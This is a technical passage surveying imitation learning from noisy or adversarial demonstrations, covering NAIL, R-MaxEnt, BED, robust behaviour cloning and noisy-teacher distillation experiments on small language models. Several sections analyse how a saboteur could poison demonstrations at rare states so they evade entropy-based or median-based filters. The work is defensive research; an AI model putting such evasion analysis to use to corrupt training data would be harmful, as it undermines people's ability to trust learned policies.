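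(If the policies themselves act partly at random, the bound has another factor, which is large when the noise often chooses actions that the policies rarely take. Such noise can hide small differences between policies.)

### A corner at the end of the route

No other offline method can avoid this exponential growth on every task. The proof uses an example that can be restated as a driving route with 99 ordinary junctions followed by the blind corner. A wrong turn at any junction puts the car on a motorway with no exits, where it stays until the recording ends. Two candidate policies are identical except at the corner, where one brakes and the other accelerates.

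If the expert makes no errors, one recording is enough to identify the right candidate. With η = 0.05 and 99 junctions before the corner, only about one recording in 160 (0.95⁹⁹) reaches the corner, and it takes about 480 recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. With 199 junctions, only about one recording in 27,000 gets there.

Better error detection wouldn't help. Every wrong turn in this example is obvious from the recording, and a perfect filter could remove all the motorway driving. But only the few recordings that reached the corner would show what to do there.

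The example also breaks the majority assumption behind RIL-Co. Although 95% of the driver's actions are correct, the car spends on average only about 20 of the 100 steps on the route, so four-fifths of the recorded pairs come from a motorway that the clean expert never uses.

### When a slip can be corrected

The theorem bounds the worst case over all tasks. In most driving, unlike on a motorway with no exits, the driver can recover from a slip. Suppose each slip affects only the next ten steps, because the driver then brings the car back to the middle of the lane. The chance that a given step is unaffected by a recent slip is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, however long the drive is.

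Sasaki and Yamashina's locomotion tests show how large the difference can be. With uniformly random actions at 30% of steps, only about one run in 56 million would complete 50 steps without an error. Yet BCND reached the expert's level under that noise, presumably because a simulated body can usually keep walking after one random action.

Some researchers disturb the expert's actions on purpose while collecting data, to record how it recovers. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends combining such recordings with undisturbed ones, and gives an example of why. Each action changes a position, and the expert always moves straight back to zero, so without noise it gets there in one step and stays. With noise of standard deviation σ added to its actions, every recorded position after the first step equals the latest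 noise value. A learner can match the expert at all those positions and still be wrong at zero, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time. The possible error grows in proportion to σ².

The theorem doesn't model an intelligent adversary either. It assumes that errors occur at the same rate in every state and that nobody chooses when they happen, although the noise policy ν can be as harmful as we like. In the motorway example, ν always picks the fatal turn. The saboteur makes 52% of the labels wrong at the blind corner and none elsewhere, so no single error rate η describes the edits. A guarantee for the noisy expert therefore doesn't cover them.

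### Asking about the learner's own states

In the online setting, the learner drives and the noisy expert only suggests actions, so a wrong suggestion at a junction no longer takes the car onto the motorway. Both candidate policies already choose correctly at the junctions, so the learner reaches the corner on every drive.

Suppose noise at the corner leads to braking or accelerating with equal probability, as in the proof. The expert's answer is then correct 97.5% of the time. The majority of answers from three drives is correct 99.8% of the time, whereas 480 recordings might not be enough to determine the correct action.

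More generally, Sriraman and colleagues bounded D by a multiple of the mismatch between the expert's noisy answers and the learner's noisy predictions, measured on the learner's own states. For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, the multiplier is of order 1/(1 − η)², which is 1.11 at η = 0.05 and does not depend on the length of the task.

They also gave an algorithm, NAIL (noise-robust aggregation for imitation learning), for known noise:

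1. Give every candidate policy the same weight.
2. Drive with a mixture of the candidates, according to their weights.
3. Ask the noisy expert for an action in each state along the way.
4. Increase the weight of candidates whose noisy versions predicted those answers well, relative to the others.
5. Return to step 2, and at the end pick the mixture from a random round.

The online method's expected error is bounded by a term of order H/(1 − η) · √(log|Π|/n). Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps therefore quadruples the number of drives needed to keep the same bound, while the offline factor at η = 0.05 grows 169-fold. Some growth is unavoidable in general, because on some tasks with partly random experts, any online method needs a number of drives proportional to H.

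Online access is so valuable here because of the noise. Foster and colleagues found that when the expert is clean, online access brings no general improvement over behaviour cloning with the logarithmic objective.

In online learning, however, a half-trained policy has to control the car, which may require a simulator or a safety driver, and a one-minute drive produces 600 questions for the expert. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) had already proved an exponential gap between offline and online learning for a narrower kind of noise, and it also reduced the number of questions. In each state, the learner estimates how much more likely the expert is to suggest the best action than the second-best, and it asks only when that margin is small compared with its own uncertainty.

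The guarantee that Sekhari and colleagues proved weakens when the expert is unsure in states it would visit if it acted without noise, but not when it is unsure in states that only a poor policy would reach. In tests on balancing a pole on a cart, their method performed as well as methods that always query the expert, while making far fewer queries.

### When nobody knows the noise

An engineer rarely knows η and ν, and without them the clean policy may be impossible to identify. Suppose the expert brakes at a corner 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time. The expert might always mean to brake and slip on 10% of visits, or might mean to accelerate on 5.3% of visits and slip on 5%. Both explanations predict the same answers, so asking the expert more questions can't distinguish them.

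Sriraman and colleagues therefore added three assumptions. The clean expert always chooses the same action in a given state, the noise rate is at most α, and the noise never gives any single action a probability above ρ. The right action then appears with probability at least 1 − α, and any wrong one with probability at most αρ. The right action is sure to be the most common if

1 − α > αρ, or equivalently α(1 + ρ) < 1.

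If ρ = 1, all the errors may be the same wrong action, and the noise rate must stay below 50%. Lowering ρ to 0.2 forces the errors to spread over at least five wrong actions and raises the limit to 83%. Counting votes at the blind corner gives the same limits, 50% with two actions and 83% with six.

Under these assumptions, an algorithm called NAILGUN achieves an expected error of order log|Π| / ((1 − α(1 + ρ))² n). The task length doesn't appear in this bound. The algorithm requires the two ceilings α and ρ, but not the actual η and ν. Noise multiplies the number of drives needed to reach a given error bound by 1/(1 − α(1 + ρ))², and the table shows how this factor changes with agreement among the errors.

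| Highest noise rate α | Errors may all agree (ρ = 1) | At most 20% of errors on one action (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 25 | 3.7 |
| 45% | 100 | 4.7 |
| 60% | no guarantee | 13 |
| 80% | no guarantee | 625 |

The middle column matches the data requirement in Angluin and Laird's analysis of randomly flipped yes-or-no labels. NAILGUN changes a candidate's weight less after each answer when errors may agree. At a 40% ceiling, one correct prediction multiplies the weight by 2.7 if ρ = 0.2, but by only 1.2 if ρ = 1.

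Online access therefore removes the penalty for task length, but it doesn't expose errors on which the answers agree. A driver who slips at a stop sign will usually give the right answer when asked again, but one who believes that stop signs on empty roads are optional will give the same wrong answer every time, so asking again won't reveal the mistake. The ceiling ρ also has to come from knowledge about the drivers, because their answers alone don't show which actions are errors.

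### Adding 31 numbers with an unreliable teacher

Sriraman and colleagues tested these ideas on small language models, where each step produces a piece of text called a token. On-policy distillation already uses online imitation. A small "student" model writes text, and a larger "teacher" model gives feedback on each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* presents this method as a way to avoid compounding error.

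In the first test, the student had to add 31 numbers between 0 and 6, modulo 7, writing down each running total. The teacher was nearly perfect, but at each step the researchers replaced its answer 20% of the time with a random digit, which had a one in seven chance of being correct. After the first wrong total, every answer was random.

Only 0.29% of the teacher's written solutions were free of errors, or about 8,800 of the 3 million in the training set. A typical solution had about five correct totals before the first mistake, so the data contained many good examples of early steps but very few of late ones. Behaviour cloning learned nothing useful from this data, although it had learned faster than any other method from a teacher that made no errors.

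Two standard versions of on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher, even after more than a million interactions. Two versions based on NAIL reached perfect accuracy. The main difference was that, during training, the standard methods had the student sample each total from its own probabilities, while the NAIL versions had it always write the most likely one.

A student that has learned the distribution of noisy answers exactly gives the correct total a probability of 83%. If it samples its answers, it gets all 31 totals right only 0.29% of the time, the same rate as the teacher, but if it always picks the most likely total, it gets them all right.

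Further tests varied the noise from 0 to 20% and the length from 3 to 31 numbers. The NAIL versions were stable in nearly all these settings, while behaviour cloning got worse as the share of flawed solutions grew. In some intermediate settings, though, a little noise helped behaviour cloning, possibly because it exposed the student to unfamiliar situations.

This experiment is a worst case by design, since one mistake makes all later feedback useless. But its errors were scattered evenly over seven digits and had no target, so scattered errors can ruin offline learning if the task is long and a mistake can't be corrected.

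### A teacher that gets every answer wrong

The second test used GSM-8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The researchers created noise by raising the teacher's *temperature*, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. At temperature 1, the teacher solved 59.89% of the test problems. At temperature 4, it solved none and often wrote gibberish. The student initially solved 9.09%.

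With the temperature-1 teacher, all the online methods did much better than behaviour cloning, and the best reached about 40%. With the temperature-4 teacher, behaviour cloning and both standard online methods ended at 0%. NAIL-R, a version of NAIL in which the teacher scores tokens the student proposes, still improved on the student's starting accuracy.

A student can learn from a teacher that gets every answer wrong at a high temperature, because raising the temperature doesn't change which token is most likely at a given point. If one token is 3,000 times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is still about 7 times as likely at temperature 4. The teacher's own text becomes incoherent over hundreds of tokens, but its next-token probabilities within a sensible solution can still be useful.

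More moderate noise may matter much less. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) compared students trained on all their own outputs, only those with noisy teacher feedback, or only those without it. All three groups reached similar performance after a similar number of updates. This is consistent with noise doing little harm in the online setting, but the paper suggests that the students' improvement may not come from matching the teacher at all.

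Robot training similarly tolerates random errors in labels. *PAVE* (2026) describes a robot policy that learns partly from its own attempts, which an automatic critic labels. Flipping 20% of those labels at random lowered the policy's score from 87.0 to 82.7 on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, and from 45.2 to 41.1 on a harder test. The flips changed only the labels, so they couldn't send the robot off course during the recorded attempts. *PAVE* treats systematic errors in rare recovery states as a separate risk that needs its own audit.

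## Consistently wrong demonstrations: R-MaxEnt and the tea-making robot

A person who shows a robot how to make tea without adding water probably didn't make a random slip. Their next demonstration will lack water too, so collecting more won't correct the mistake. Hussein and colleagues wanted to find demonstrations like this among a handful of correct ones, without a simulator or labels. They called their method RM-ENT in the workshop paper and R-MaxEnt in the conference paper that contains the 2021 claim. It gives each demonstration a single weight, so a recording counts or doesn't count as a whole.

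### Matching the averages

R-MaxEnt describes behaviour through *features*, which are numbers that depend on the state and the action. One feature might equal 1 when the robot adds a tea bag to an empty cup, and 0 otherwise. Feature matching requires the learned policy π to have the same average as the demonstrations on every feature fᵢ:

Σ p̃(s) π(a|s) fᵢ(s,a) = Σ p̃(s) π̃(a|s) fᵢ(s,a).

Both sums run over all states and actions. Here p̃(s) is state s's share of the recordings, and π̃(a|s) is how often the demonstrators chose action a in that state.

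If the demonstrators added the tea bag to an empty cup 80% of the time, the policy has to do so too, but this feature doesn't determine the other 20%. R-MaxEnt fills the gap by maximum entropy. Among all the policies that match, it picks the one with the highest

H(π) = −Σ p̃(s) Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

which measures how unpredictable the actions are. With seven possible actions, each of the other six would get 3.3%. The resulting policy always has the softmax form

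π(a|s) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(s,a)) / z(s),

where λᵢ is a strength that the algorithm learns for feature i, and z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is multinomial logistic regression, a standard classification method. Without the weights, R-MaxEnt would be behaviour cloning with a simple model.

### Choosing which demonstrations to trust

Each demonstration d gets a weight w_d between 0 and 1, and the weights have to add up to M, the number of demonstrations that the user is prepared to trust. Hussein and colleagues assume that M is known. The full problem is

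min over w, max over π, of H(π),

where both the entropy and the feature averages now use the weighted demonstrations. For any given weights, the policy is the least committed one that matches. The weights then go to the set of demonstrations for which even that policy is predictable.

The derivation in the workshop paper by Hussein and colleagues turns this into a simpler problem, which is to minimise

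−(1/M) Σ w_d c_d

over the weights and the λᵢ together. Written out, c_d is the average of log π(a|s) over the pairs in demonstration d, so −c_d is the usual behaviour-cloning penalty. R-MaxEnt therefore looks for the M demonstrations that one policy can fit best. If the policy were fixed, the answer would be to give weight 1 to the M demonstrations with the lowest penalties and 0 to the rest.

But the policy changes with the weights, which makes the problem non-convex, so a solver can get stuck on a poor solution. Hussein and colleagues found that their solver did very well in practice. *Optimal Robust Maximum Entropy Behavioral Cloning*, a later master's thesis by Mikulis-Borsoi (2026) from the same university, corrects key errors in the earlier formulations and gives a version that guarantees the best selection for a given M.

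M is hard to choose. In one test with four correct and two wrong demonstrations, R-MaxEnt gave each correct one a weight of 1 and each wrong one a weight of 0. Those weights add up to 4, so M must have been 4, the number of correct demonstrations. If M had been 5, the wrong demonstrations would have received a total weight of 1, and if it had been 3, the method would have lost a quarter of the good data.

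### Random and wrong demonstrations side by side

The workshop paper directly compares the two kinds of bad demonstration, which is rare. In the comparison, an agent has to cross a 5-by-5 grid from the lower left to the upper right, and R-MaxEnt gets no information about which recordings are correct.

| Demonstrations | Weight of each correct one | Weight of each bad one | Accuracy of the policy |
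|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct | 0.5 | none present | 100% |
| Two correct, one adversarial | 0.5 | 0 | 83% |
| Two correct, three random | 0.5 | 0 | 92% |

The last column shows a worse result with the adversarial demonstration than with the random ones, but the correct demonstrations are a more likely cause, because a demonstration with zero weight has no effect on the policy. The 100% result came from two different correct examples, while each of the other tests apparently used one correct example twice, and they didn't use the same one.

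R-MaxEnt rejected one adversarial demonstration when there were two correct ones, but it rejected random demonstrations even when they outnumbered the correct ones three to two. Hussein and colleagues explain that random actions raise the entropy, so more randomness makes detection easier.

To see why agreement matters, suppose five recordings, two of them correct, pass through the same squares, with four possible moves in each, and M is 3. The table gives the average entropy per square (with natural logarithms) for each way of keeping three recordings.

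| Recordings kept | The three bad ones move at random | The three bad ones share one wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct, one bad | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| One correct, two bad | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Three bad | 0.77 | 0 |

When the three bad recordings are random, they differ from each other as well as from the correct ones, so keeping both correct recordings gives the lowest entropy. A random walk can even be inconsistent within a single recording, by leaving the same square in different directions. If the bad recordings all make the same wrong move, they form the most consistent group, and R-MaxEnt would keep all three and drop both correct ones.

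Entropy can't do better than this, because it doesn't depend on what the actions are called. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout a dataset wouldn't change its entropy.

### Swapped actions in Mountain Car and Acrobot

Hussein and colleagues then moved to Mountain Car and to Acrobot, in which a two-link pendulum has to swing its free end upwards. In the conference paper's adversarial demonstrations, the agent carried out the opposite of a good policy's actions. The workshop paper mentions swapping only the recorded actions.

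The conference tests used six demonstrations at a time. When all six were correct, R-MaxEnt and plain behaviour cloning did worse than the inverse methods, which could train in a simulator. When two of the six were adversarial, R-MaxEnt removed them and kept its accuracy, while the other methods got worse.

Once the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, every method in the workshop paper ended up with what Hussein and colleagues call a random-like policy. But the score may not show what R-MaxEnt learned. The swapped demonstrations agree with each other, so a policy that fits them should strongly favor particular actions. In Mountain Car, a good policy builds up speed by pushing in the direction the car is already moving, while the opposite policy slows the car down. Neither a braking car nor one that pushes at random will normally reach the top of the hill, so both get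 about the same score.

These results do not fit well with the 2021 claim. Like the methods that Hussein and colleagues set aside, R-MaxEnt has a limit, and that limit is stricter for the consistent errors the method was meant to catch than for random ones. Hussein and colleagues also blur the distinction they drew when they argue for R-MaxEnt. They write that an adversarial demonstration "adds incorrect (or 'random') information to the model", which raises the model's entropy. Random information does raise entropy, but incorrect information does so only if it disagrees with the rest of the data.

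### Making tea

For the robot test, three participants made tea 12 times each, which gave 36 recordings. They could choose the order of the steps but had to use all the ingredients. A neural network identified seven basic actions in the videos, such as adding milk and stirring. A state was the set of actions completed so far, so there were 2⁷ = 128 possible states. The features described the order of actions, such as adding sugar before stirring.

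A demonstration counted as correct if it included the tea bag, hot water, milk and sugar and ended with stirring. Hussein and colleagues added increasing numbers of adversarial demonstrations, which left out an ingredient. Both R-MaxEnt and behaviour cloning chose the right actions 100% of the time when every demonstration was correct. Behaviour cloning got worse as adversarial demonstrations were added, while R-MaxEnt held steady until the adversarial demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones. A person guided a Yumi robot's arms through each basic action, and the robot then made tea by following the learned sequence.

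Describing the task as a sequence of about seven actions probably helped, because one missing ingredient is a large part of such a short recording, and the cup's state stays different until the end. A robot that learned directly from joint positions would have hundreds of nearly identical movements for each action, so the missing ingredient would be a much smaller part of the data.

Hussein and Begum (2023), in *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning*, extended the idea to raw video. They set M to half the number of demonstrations, reasoning that a dataset with more wrong videos than right ones isn't fit for learning anyway. In the tea task, some videos skipped the tea bag, the hot water or turning off the oven. The method caught every one of these, even when they made up 8 of 18 videos, with an average accuracy of 90%. (Its mistakes were correct videos that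 it rejected.)

Most participants put the tea bag in before the sugar and milk, but a few put it in afterwards. This also makes good tea, but Hussein and Begum label it "sub-optimal". When they mixed these videos with the usual kind, the method flagged every sub-optimal one, just as it had flagged every unsafe one. When the pool contained both sub-optimal and unsafe videos, the two kinds got different weights, but separating them required giving a clustering algorithm the number of groups.

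The method works even when the incorrect demonstrations share the same error, as long as they are a minority. In a second test, on videos of people preparing salads, all the incorrect videos lacked the dressing. The method caught all six incorrect videos when there were ten correct ones.

### A mistake that adds almost no entropy

Leaving the oven on is dangerous, but it may be a tiny part of a long recording. Suppose ten people each guide a robot through making tea in 100 small steps, all passing through the same 100 states, and one step is turning off the oven. Nine recordings are identical and correct. The table shows how much entropy the tenth adds in four cases, again assuming four possible actions per step.

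| The tenth recording | Steps that differ | Entropy added |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong action at every step | 100 | 0.325 |
| A random action at every step | about 75 | 0.244 |
| A harmless variation, such as stirring the other way | 5 | 0.016 |
| The oven stays on | 1 | 0.003 |

In each state where the tenth recording differs, the policy's probabilities become 90% and 10%, giving an entropy of 0.325. The last column multiplies this entropy by the share of steps that differ. The recording that leaves the oven on therefore adds about a hundredth as much entropy as one that is wrong throughout, and a fifth as much as the harmless variation.

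Now suppose the pool has eight standard recordings, one with the harmless variation and one that leaves the oven on, and M is 9. Dropping the harmless recording leaves an entropy of 0.0035, while dropping the dangerous one leaves 0.0174, so R-MaxEnt would drop the harmless recording and keep the dangerous one. Setting M to 8 removes both, but a real dataset contains many harmless variations, and a setting strict enough to remove the dangerous recording would remove all of them too.

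The policy would still turn the oven off about 89% of the time, because eight of the nine remaining recordings do so. With only one bad recording, the main harm is that people may wrongly believe the filtered data is clean. But someone who can add many such recordings, like the saboteur at the blind corner, could change the policy in that one state while adding very little entropy overall.

*Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations* (Alipanah, 2025) builds similar attacks against ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which has no weights. The attacker looks for the policy that earns the least true reward while keeping its average features within a distance ε of the expert's. The paper compares these attacks with random behaviour under the same limit, so both kinds of bad demonstration had to look similarly normal.

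One test was CliffWorld, a grid where the agent has to walk past a cliff without falling off. Making 10% of the demonstrations malicious lowered the learned policy's score about as much as making 50% random. Alipanah didn't specify which steps the attack should change, but the errors clustered near the edge of the cliff, where they did the most harm. The effect was weaker in a larger, four-room grid, which had milder penalties and gave the agent more time to recover.

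If the learner matches the average features exactly and the reward is a weighted sum of them, its expected reward is

(1 − δ) V_E + δ V_A,

where δ is the share of malicious demonstrations, V_E is the expert's reward and V_A is the attacker's. The loss is then δ(V_E − V_A). By this formula, equal damage from 10% and 50% means that each malicious demonstration cost about five times as much reward as each random one.

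Alipanah didn't test R-MaxEnt, and the attacker had the unusual advantage of knowing the true reward and how the environment worked. But R-MaxEnt compares demonstrations by their features, so a limit on how far the features can move seems likely to make malicious demonstrations harder for it to distinguish. In a preliminary attempt at detection, Alipanah used a neural network to compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers. The malicious trajectories were visibly separate from the expert ones, though less clearly in CliffWorld, the more dangerous environment.

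### Collecting mistakes from beginners

Researchers designed the errors used to test R-MaxEnt. For *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) instead collected demonstrations from people with no experience of robots. Their dataset, Layman V1.0, contains 1,200 demonstrations by 15 participants, who controlled the robots by tilting and turning a phone. Three of the tasks were simulated: lifting a block, moving a can to a bin and fitting a square nut onto a peg. The other two, closing a drawer and moving a spoon into a cup, used a real Sawyer robot arm.

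The dataset separates people who struggled but finished the task from people who failed. It also includes deliberate failures, such as picking up the spoon neatly and then throwing it on the table. The first author, an expert, recorded the deliberate failures for the simulated tasks, and lay participants recorded some for the real robot.

Sojib and Begum replaced 20% of a correct dataset with each kind of error in turn and trained BC-RNN, a behaviour-cloning network with a memory of recent steps, on the result. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

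| Training data | Lift | Can | Square | Drawer | Spoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% struggled | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 20% failed | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 20% failed on purpose | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Honest mistakes did more harm than deliberate failures on every task except Spoon. In the deliberate failures, the expert did the task efficiently up to the point of failing, so most of each recording was good training data. Nobody chose these failures to mislead a learner, so the result doesn't show that honest mistakes are worse than sabotage in general.

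### BED: keeping the demonstrations that fit together

To find the errors, Sojib and Begum developed BED (behaviour cloning for error discovery). It replaces R-MaxEnt's hand-made features with a neural network that can work from camera images. In its basic form, it minimises

Σ wᵢ Eᵢ + k (m|D| − Σ wᵢ)²,

where Eᵢ is the policy's average squared error on demonstration i, |D| is the number of demonstrations, and m is the share that the user expects to be correct. The second term, whose strength is k, pushes the total weight towards m|D|.

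The effect on a single weight follows from the slope of this formula. A weight rises if

Eᵢ < 2k (m|D| − Σ wᵢ)

and falls if Eᵢ is larger. All the demonstrations face the same threshold, so those that the policy fits well move towards 1 and the others towards 0. The policy trains at the same time, mostly on the demonstrations with high weights. At the end, BED rounds the weights, and any other algorithm can learn from the demonstrations that remain.

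The full version also compares each demonstration's path with a weighted average path, using the network's internal representation of the images. On the real robot, this comparison identified more of the struggling participants.

BED explicitly assumes that most demonstrations are correct and that the correct ones are more consistent with each other than the incorrect ones are. Sojib and Begum quote Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike, but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The comparison fits beginners who fumble with a phone, but not several people who have misunderstood the task in the same way.

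The table shows how many errors BED missed when 20% of the demonstrations were wrong and m was 0.8.

| Task | Struggled | Failed | Failed on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Can | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Square | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Drawer | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Spoon | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Total | 8 of 104 | 15 of 104 | 27 of 104 |

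BED missed 8% of the struggling demonstrations, 14% of the failed ones and 26% of the deliberate failures. Sojib and Begum attribute the last figure to the skill of the person who made the deliberate failures. Carrying the can smoothly and then throwing it away has a lot in common with carrying it smoothly to the bin. The recording in the oven example also agrees with the correct ones nearly everywhere.

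The choice of demonstrators may have affected the results too. The first author recorded the correct demonstrations for every task except Square, so BED was often separating one expert's recordings from those of many beginners. One person is likely to be more consistent than a group, even if everyone in the group does the task well. On the Can task, the same expert also recorded the deliberate failures, which could be another reason they were hard to spot.

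Removing the demonstrations that BED rejected raised BC-RNN's success rate. With 20% failed demonstrations, the rate rose from 0.71 to 0.90 on Lift and from 0.23 to 0.52 on Square. On the real robot, it rose from 0 to 1.0 for the drawer and from 0.2 to 1.0 for the spoon. BCND's success rates were only 0 to 0.22 across all five tasks, but Sojib and Begum hadn't tuned its settings, and its network lacked BC-RNN's memory.

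### How many to keep

Like R-MaxEnt, BED needs a rough estimate of how many demonstrations to trust. Sojib and Begum varied the true number of errors on the Can task and reported few misses throughout, but some of these results are hard to interpret. With m = 0.8, BED should drop 30 of the 150 demonstrations, so if 60 are wrong, at least 30 wrong ones should remain. Yet they reported 0 misses. Either BED dropped more demonstrations than m implies, or the reported count measures something else in this case.

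They also removed the target number and relied on the path comparison. BED then missed 0 to 5 errors and rejected 2 or 3 correct demonstrations in each test. But on tasks where they used only the basic formula, removing the target made every weight fall to zero, because an empty dataset has no error.

Mikulis-Borsoi compared R-MaxEnt and the newer version on clean and poisoned data, and found robustness in some settings and failure in others. The thesis reports sensitivity to M and failures when the non-experts' behaviour is correlated. The failures with correlated behaviour would be expected from the grid example, because a better solver will find the most consistent group more reliably, even if that group is wrong.

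Selecting for consistency can also hurt a policy when nobody has made a mistake. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2026) cite findings that varied demonstrations can help a policy more than a larger number of them. Inefficient but successful demonstrations can be useful because they cover more states, but a filter that selects for agreement will tend to remove them. *Robot Data Curation* (2025) uses a related measure, the mutual information between states and actions, which is the overall entropy of the actions minus their entropy once the state is known. This measure rises when actions vary more across states, but it also rises when actions are more predictable within each state, whether or not they are right.

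Rejecting whole demonstrations also wastes usable data, since a failed attempt may be fine until the last few seconds. *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Ghattas and Begum, 2025) uses BED only as a first stage. A second stage divides the recordings into subtasks and measures how far each segment's features are from those typical of its subtask. This could isolate the moment when someone throws the can, because the throw takes up most of the final segment but only a small part of the whole recording. The user still has to decide how many segments to reject.

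## Defences against an adversary who alters part of the data

R-MaxEnt and BED keep the demonstrations that fit together best, so they help little against an adversary who makes false demonstrations that also fit. Robust Behaviour Cloning, which Liu and colleagues built around their definition of corrupted data, allows the false data to take any form, as long as its share of the state-action pairs, ε, is below one half.

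### Median-of-means

The method rests on a way of averaging that a few extreme values can't upset:

1. Split the values at random into batches of equal size.
2. Take the mean of each batch.
3. Take the median of those means.

Suppose nine recordings of the same bend give steering angles of 9, 11, 10, 12, 10, 11, 9, 509 and 10 degrees. Their mean is 65.7 degrees. Splitting them in order into three batches of three gives batch means of 10, 11 and 176 degrees, whose median is 11 degrees.

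A plain median would also have ignored the 509. Batches help because averaging within them smooths out ordinary noise, and larger batches smooth it better. But one false value can spoil its whole batch, and larger batches mean fewer of them, so an adversary can spoil a larger share with the same number of false values.

Robust Behaviour Cloning applies this to the penalties that behaviour cloning minimises. Suppose an adversary has altered 900 of 9,000 pairs. A good policy gives the action in each unaltered pair a probability of 0.9 and the action in each altered pair a probability of one in a million. A hedging policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The good policy's average penalty is 1.48, nearly all of it from the altered pairs. The hedging policy's is 0.62, so ordinary behaviour cloning selects it over the good policy.

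Suppose we split the pairs into 3,000 batches of three. The 900 false pairs can fall in at most 900 batches. In each of the other 2,100, the good policy has an average penalty of 0.11 and the hedging policy 0.51. The good policy's penalty is therefore 0.40 lower in most batches, so the median difference is also 0.40.

The full objective is

min over π, max over π′, of median over j of [ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′)],

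where ℓⱼ(π) is the average penalty of policy π on batch j. For each candidate π, the formula finds the challenger π′ that beats it by the most in the median batch. It then picks the candidate with the smallest such deficit.

### How large the batches can be

With N pairs and batches of size b, there are N/b batches, and the adversary can touch at most εN of them. That is a share of εb. Liu and colleagues require

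b ≤ 1/(3ε),

which keeps this share at or below one third. For ε = 0.1 the limit is 3.3, which allows the batches of three in the example.

The median batch may still contain a false pair, because the difference between the two policies' penalties can be quite ordinary if both fit that pair about equally badly. But the rule limits how far the adversary can move the median's value. If the adversary alters 900 of 3,000 batches, they can move the median only as far as about the 29th or 71st percentile of the clean batches.

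The rule is stricter than the definition of corruption requires. At ε = 0.2 it allows only batches of one pair, so the method no longer averages anything, and when ε is above one third it allows no batches. A batch size limit just below 1/(2ε) would still keep most batches clean and would work for any ε below one half.

The user also has to know an upper bound on ε. Suppose the user assumes 10% and chooses batches of three, but the adversary has altered 20% of the pairs. In the worst case, 60% of the batches contain an altered pair. Because the split is random, the expected share is lower, at 49%, but that leaves almost no margin.

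### What the guarantee leaves open

Liu and colleagues state their guarantee for a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. With high probability,

average of TV(π̂, π_E)² ≤ C · (log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ).

TV is the total variation distance. It is 0 if the learned policy π̂ and the expert's policy π_E choose actions with the same probabilities, and 1 if they never choose the same action. The average is over the states the expert visits. C is a constant, δ sets the allowed probability of failure, and τ is the value of the objective at the solution. Without τ, this is the usual rate for behaviour cloning on clean data.

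According to Liu and colleagues, τ has one part of order ε and another that comes from imperfect optimisation. More data doesn't shrink the first part. Some floor like this is unavoidable, since by the malicious-noise bound no method can guarantee an error below 11% in general when an adversary controls 10% of the examples.

The guarantee for total reward is weaker. It multiplies the square root of the same bracket by the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. With a horizon of 100 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 100. If the bracket is 0.1, the bound is about 3,200 before the constant, so it adds no information.

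An average over states can also hide a dangerous mistake. If the blind corner makes up half a percent of the driving, always accelerating there adds only 0.005 to the average. The saboteur can cause this by altering only about a quarter of a percent of the data, far less than the method is meant to withstand.

Taking the median can cause errors at the corner even when nobody has altered the data. Suppose the 9,000 pairs include 45 from the corner, all correct. Compare a policy that brakes there with one that accelerates there and is otherwise identical. At least 2,955 of the 3,000 batches contain no pair from the corner, and the two policies have the same penalty on those batches. The median difference is therefore zero, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them. Ordinary behaviour cloning would choose the right one, because the 45 penalties count towards its average.

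This example also conflicts with the theorem. If these two policies are the only candidates, both solve the problem with τ = 0, and the bound then implies that the error vanishes as N grows. But the accelerating policy's error stays at 0.005 however large N is. The proof goes wrong when it multiplies the evidence from one batch by N/b, which treats three pairs as representative of all 9,000. A bound with a separate term of order ε would be consistent with the example, but a small τ still couldn't certify that a policy is accurate, contrary to what Liu and colleagues suggest.

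The size of this blind spot depends on the batch size b. If a policy is wrong in a share q of the expert's states, a random batch contains none of those states with probability (1 − q)ᵇ. When this probability is above one half, the median is usually zero. The table gives the largest such q for several assumed values of ε.

| Assumed share altered (ε) | Largest batch size allowed | Batches the adversary can touch | Share of states where errors can leave the median unchanged |
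|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 33% | 2% |
| 5% | 6 | 30% | 11% |
| 10% | 3 | 30% | 21% |
| 15% | 2 | 30% | 29% |
| 20% | 1 | 20% | 50% |

In most rows, the blind spot is about twice the assumed share of false data. Preparing for a stronger adversary therefore makes the method less sensitive to honest examples of rare situations. (The table compares policies that are identical in all other states. A neural network that learns to brake at other corners may well get this one right too.)

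### Random edits in PyBullet

Nobody can search through every pair of neural networks, so Liu and colleagues used a shortcut. It starts with two random networks, π and π′, and repeats these steps:

1. Shuffle the data and split it into batches.
2. Compute ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) on each batch.
3. Find the batch with the median difference.
4. Adjust π to lower the difference on that batch, and π′ to raise it.

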